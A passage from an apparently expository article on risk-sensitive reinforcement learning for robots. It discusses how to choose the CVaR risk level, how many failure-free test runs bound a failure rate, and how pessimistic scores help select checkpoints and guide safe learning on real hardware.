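| Adaptive Risk-Tendency | Spread of the worst predicted returns | The critic's tail is accurate at the new site |
| Distance rule | Distance to the nearest obstacle | The sensors can see the danger |
| DRL-ORA | Uncertainty about the model | The uncertainty estimate is sound and shrinks with experience |
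| Go2 bandit | Rewards collected on the spot | The robot can afford to try each policy, and the ground stays the same |

Each assumption can fail. If a robot has repeatedly fallen down a staircase in simulation, the staircase is familiar, so ARA would treat it as safe. A critic trained without moss may predict a narrow spread of returns on a mossy path, and the spread rule would then select the bold setting when the robot should be cautious.

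Zhang and colleagues compared two of the rules with fixed settings of α, using a standard critic in each case. On the hard boat course, the distance rule reached the goal in 74.0% of trips, the plain average in 73.3% and the spread rule in 65.3%. In a simulated indoor drone task, the best fixed setting, α = 0.5, succeeded in 70.2% of flights, the spread rule in 68.7% and the distance rule in 63.3%. Neither rule clearly beat the best fixed α, but that α was known only after the tests, so a rule that comes within two points of it without those tests could still be useful.

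Their own method avoids choosing α by scoring each action under the least favourable weights within a set distance of equal weights. The boat succeeded in 86.7% of hard trips with this score, compared with 82.7% when the same critic used the plain average. The distance is so small that, for normally distributed returns, the score is only about a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean, which corresponds to α of about 0.95. The distance for the drone is even smaller. Most of the improvement over the standard critic therefore came from training, and very little from caution on deployment. They also tuned the distance on separate simulated scenarios, so it is still unclear what value to use at an unfamiliar site, as it is with α.

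### How many test runs a safety claim needs

A robot that completes $n$ test runs without a failure may still have a failure rate $p$ above zero. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Such a result therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For fifteen runs, the exact bound is about 18%.

The same reasoning gives a bound on CVaR. Let $m$ be the highest cost in $n$ runs and $M$ the highest cost that any run could have. With 95% confidence, a new run costs more than $m$ with probability at most about $3/n$, and the excess cannot be larger than $M-m$. Using $m$ as the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives

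$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; m + \frac{3}{\alpha n}\,(M-m)$$

The table shows what could be concluded at α = 0.05 if a robot completed every crossing without falling. It assigns a cost of 20 to a crossing without a fall and 200 to one with a fall. The walking time assumes 80 seconds per run, as in the Go2's trial on turf.

| Runs without a fall | Fall rate at most | CVaR at most | Walking time |
|---|---|---|---|
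| 15 | 18% | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 195 | 80 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 56 | 6.7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24 | 67 hours |

With fewer than about $3/\alpha$ runs, the bound is no better than the worst possible cost. One fall in 300 runs makes $m$ equal to 200 and this simple bound useless. If only the two costs are possible, the designer can instead calculate an upper bound on the fall rate, which is about 1.6% in this case and implies a CVaR of at most 77.

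Costs that can take any value between two limits need more data. A general inequality limits how far the observed cost distribution can lie from the true one. Using it to bound CVaR from above to within about a tenth of the cost range takes roughly 60,000 runs at α = 0.05 and 2,400 at α = 0.25. These figures allow for the worst-case distribution, so a particular robot may need fewer runs, but the designer would have to know something about the tail to justify that.

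*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) develops bounds of this kind for a large family of coherent risk measures. It verifies a controller by estimating an upper limit on its risk from sampled runs, and uses the same limits to choose between controllers. The paper describes its bounds as "quite conservative" and gives reducing the number of samples needed as a goal, to make hardware tests practical.

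A designer can easily collect 60,000 simulated runs, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. On hardware, it is more practical to test under conditions that make failures common, as on the Go2's ramp. But such tests measure the failure rate on that ramp, and converting it to a failure rate in daily use requires knowing how often the robot will meet such ramps.

### Which checkpoint to deploy

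Training produces thousands of versions of a policy, called checkpoints. The average return rises, levels off and then fluctuates, so many checkpoints look equally good in simulation. Khor and Weng say that practitioners usually pick one by trial and error, and they tested whether choosing by a score computed in simulation could work better.

Researchers trained walking policies for the G1 humanoid and measured how 13 checkpoints from one training run performed on the physical robot as it stepped in place. They then compared the ranking on the robot with several predicted rankings, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The return during training correlated negatively with the ranking on the robot. The correlation was below 0.25 both for tests in a second simulator and for tests in which a trained opponent pushed the simulated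 robot.

Khor and Weng's own prediction is close to a CVaR. It is the lowest average reward that a limited reweighting of the states the robot visited in the second simulator can produce. The dual form of CVaR caps each weight at 1/α, whereas Khor and Weng limit the average squared weight to $1+k$. Their limit permits every reweighting that CVaR permits at α = 1/(1+k), and some others. At $k$ = 2.5, the prediction is therefore at least as pessimistic as CVaR at α = 0.29, applied to the rewards of individual states instead of whole runs. With this setting, the correlation with the real ranking rose to 0.55.

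Khor and Weng tested another five checkpoints on the G1 as it walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. When they scored only the steadiness of the torso, both ordinary simulated rankings had a correlation of −0.3 with the real one. The pessimistic score reached a correlation of 0.9 when computed from simulations with random pushes. With the fuller reward, the ordinary score from simulations with pushes already ranked all five correctly.

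These are small samples. Two unrelated rankings of 13 items would reach a correlation of 0.55 about one time in 40, and two unrelated rankings of five items would reach 0.9 about one time in 24. Khor and Weng also tried several values of $k$ and have no rule for choosing it before the hardware tests.

The claimed proof that the pessimistic score never ranks policies worse than the plain average assumes that shifting weight towards low rewards always reduces the variance. This is false when failures are rare. If the reward is 0 in 1% of cases and 1 otherwise, the variance is about 0.01. Raising the share of failures to 10% increases it to 0.09. The experiments are better evidence for the method, and they suggest that a tail measure may be useful for choosing a policy even if training used the plain average.

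Xu and Tran had a similar experience with their pendulum. They tested all their retrained controllers on the cart, and only one worked. It was trained with three motor properties varied by up to 5%. The others were trained without randomisation or with four or more properties varied by 10%. Since the number of properties and the range changed together, the test does not show which one caused the failures. Xu and Tran conclude that expected return alone is not enough to select a controller.

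### Learning on the robot after transfer

A policy that keeps learning on the robot could correct errors missed in simulation and adapt to changes such as wear, but it has to try actions on real hardware. CARL was designed for this stage, although it was tested only in simulation. As data from the new environment arrive, its networks' predictions agree more closely, and the worst half of the predicted outcomes moves towards the average. CARL therefore becomes less cautious about model error without a schedule for α. However, nearly every method, including CARL, which trained on poles between 0.4 and 0.8 long, failed in nearly every episode with poles of 1.5 or longer.

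Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, continued training on a physical KUKA robot arm. They first trained a policy with wide domain randomisation, varying joint stiffness and damping, for example, between 10 and 1,000. A separate critic predicted the cost of unsafe events, such as reaching a joint's rotation limit. They then estimated how much each weight in the policy network mattered for the general policy and penalised changes to the important weights during training on the real arm.

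In a task where the arm had to reach a target and hold still, policies that adapted only to the reward learned to move faster, overshot, ran into the safety limits and did not recover. Policies that also adapted to the cost stayed within the limits on average, even though the limit was ten times stricter than in simulation. Without the penalty on changing weights, they became good at the current target but worse at the others.

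In the second task, the arm practised grasping a box in one position for 100 episodes of up to 20 seconds, or about half an hour at most. Grasping success rose from 20% to 60% across five training seeds. If this means one grasp per seed, successes rose from one in five to three in five, and chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in four.

Josifovski and colleagues limit the average cost, not its tail. Even a hundred practice episodes without a violation would show only that violations happen less than about 3% of the time. Their method assumes that the real robot lies within the range of the randomised simulations, and it can't yet detect when this assumption fails. A worn gearbox or a new floor surface could take the robot outside that range without any signal to stop learning or slow down.
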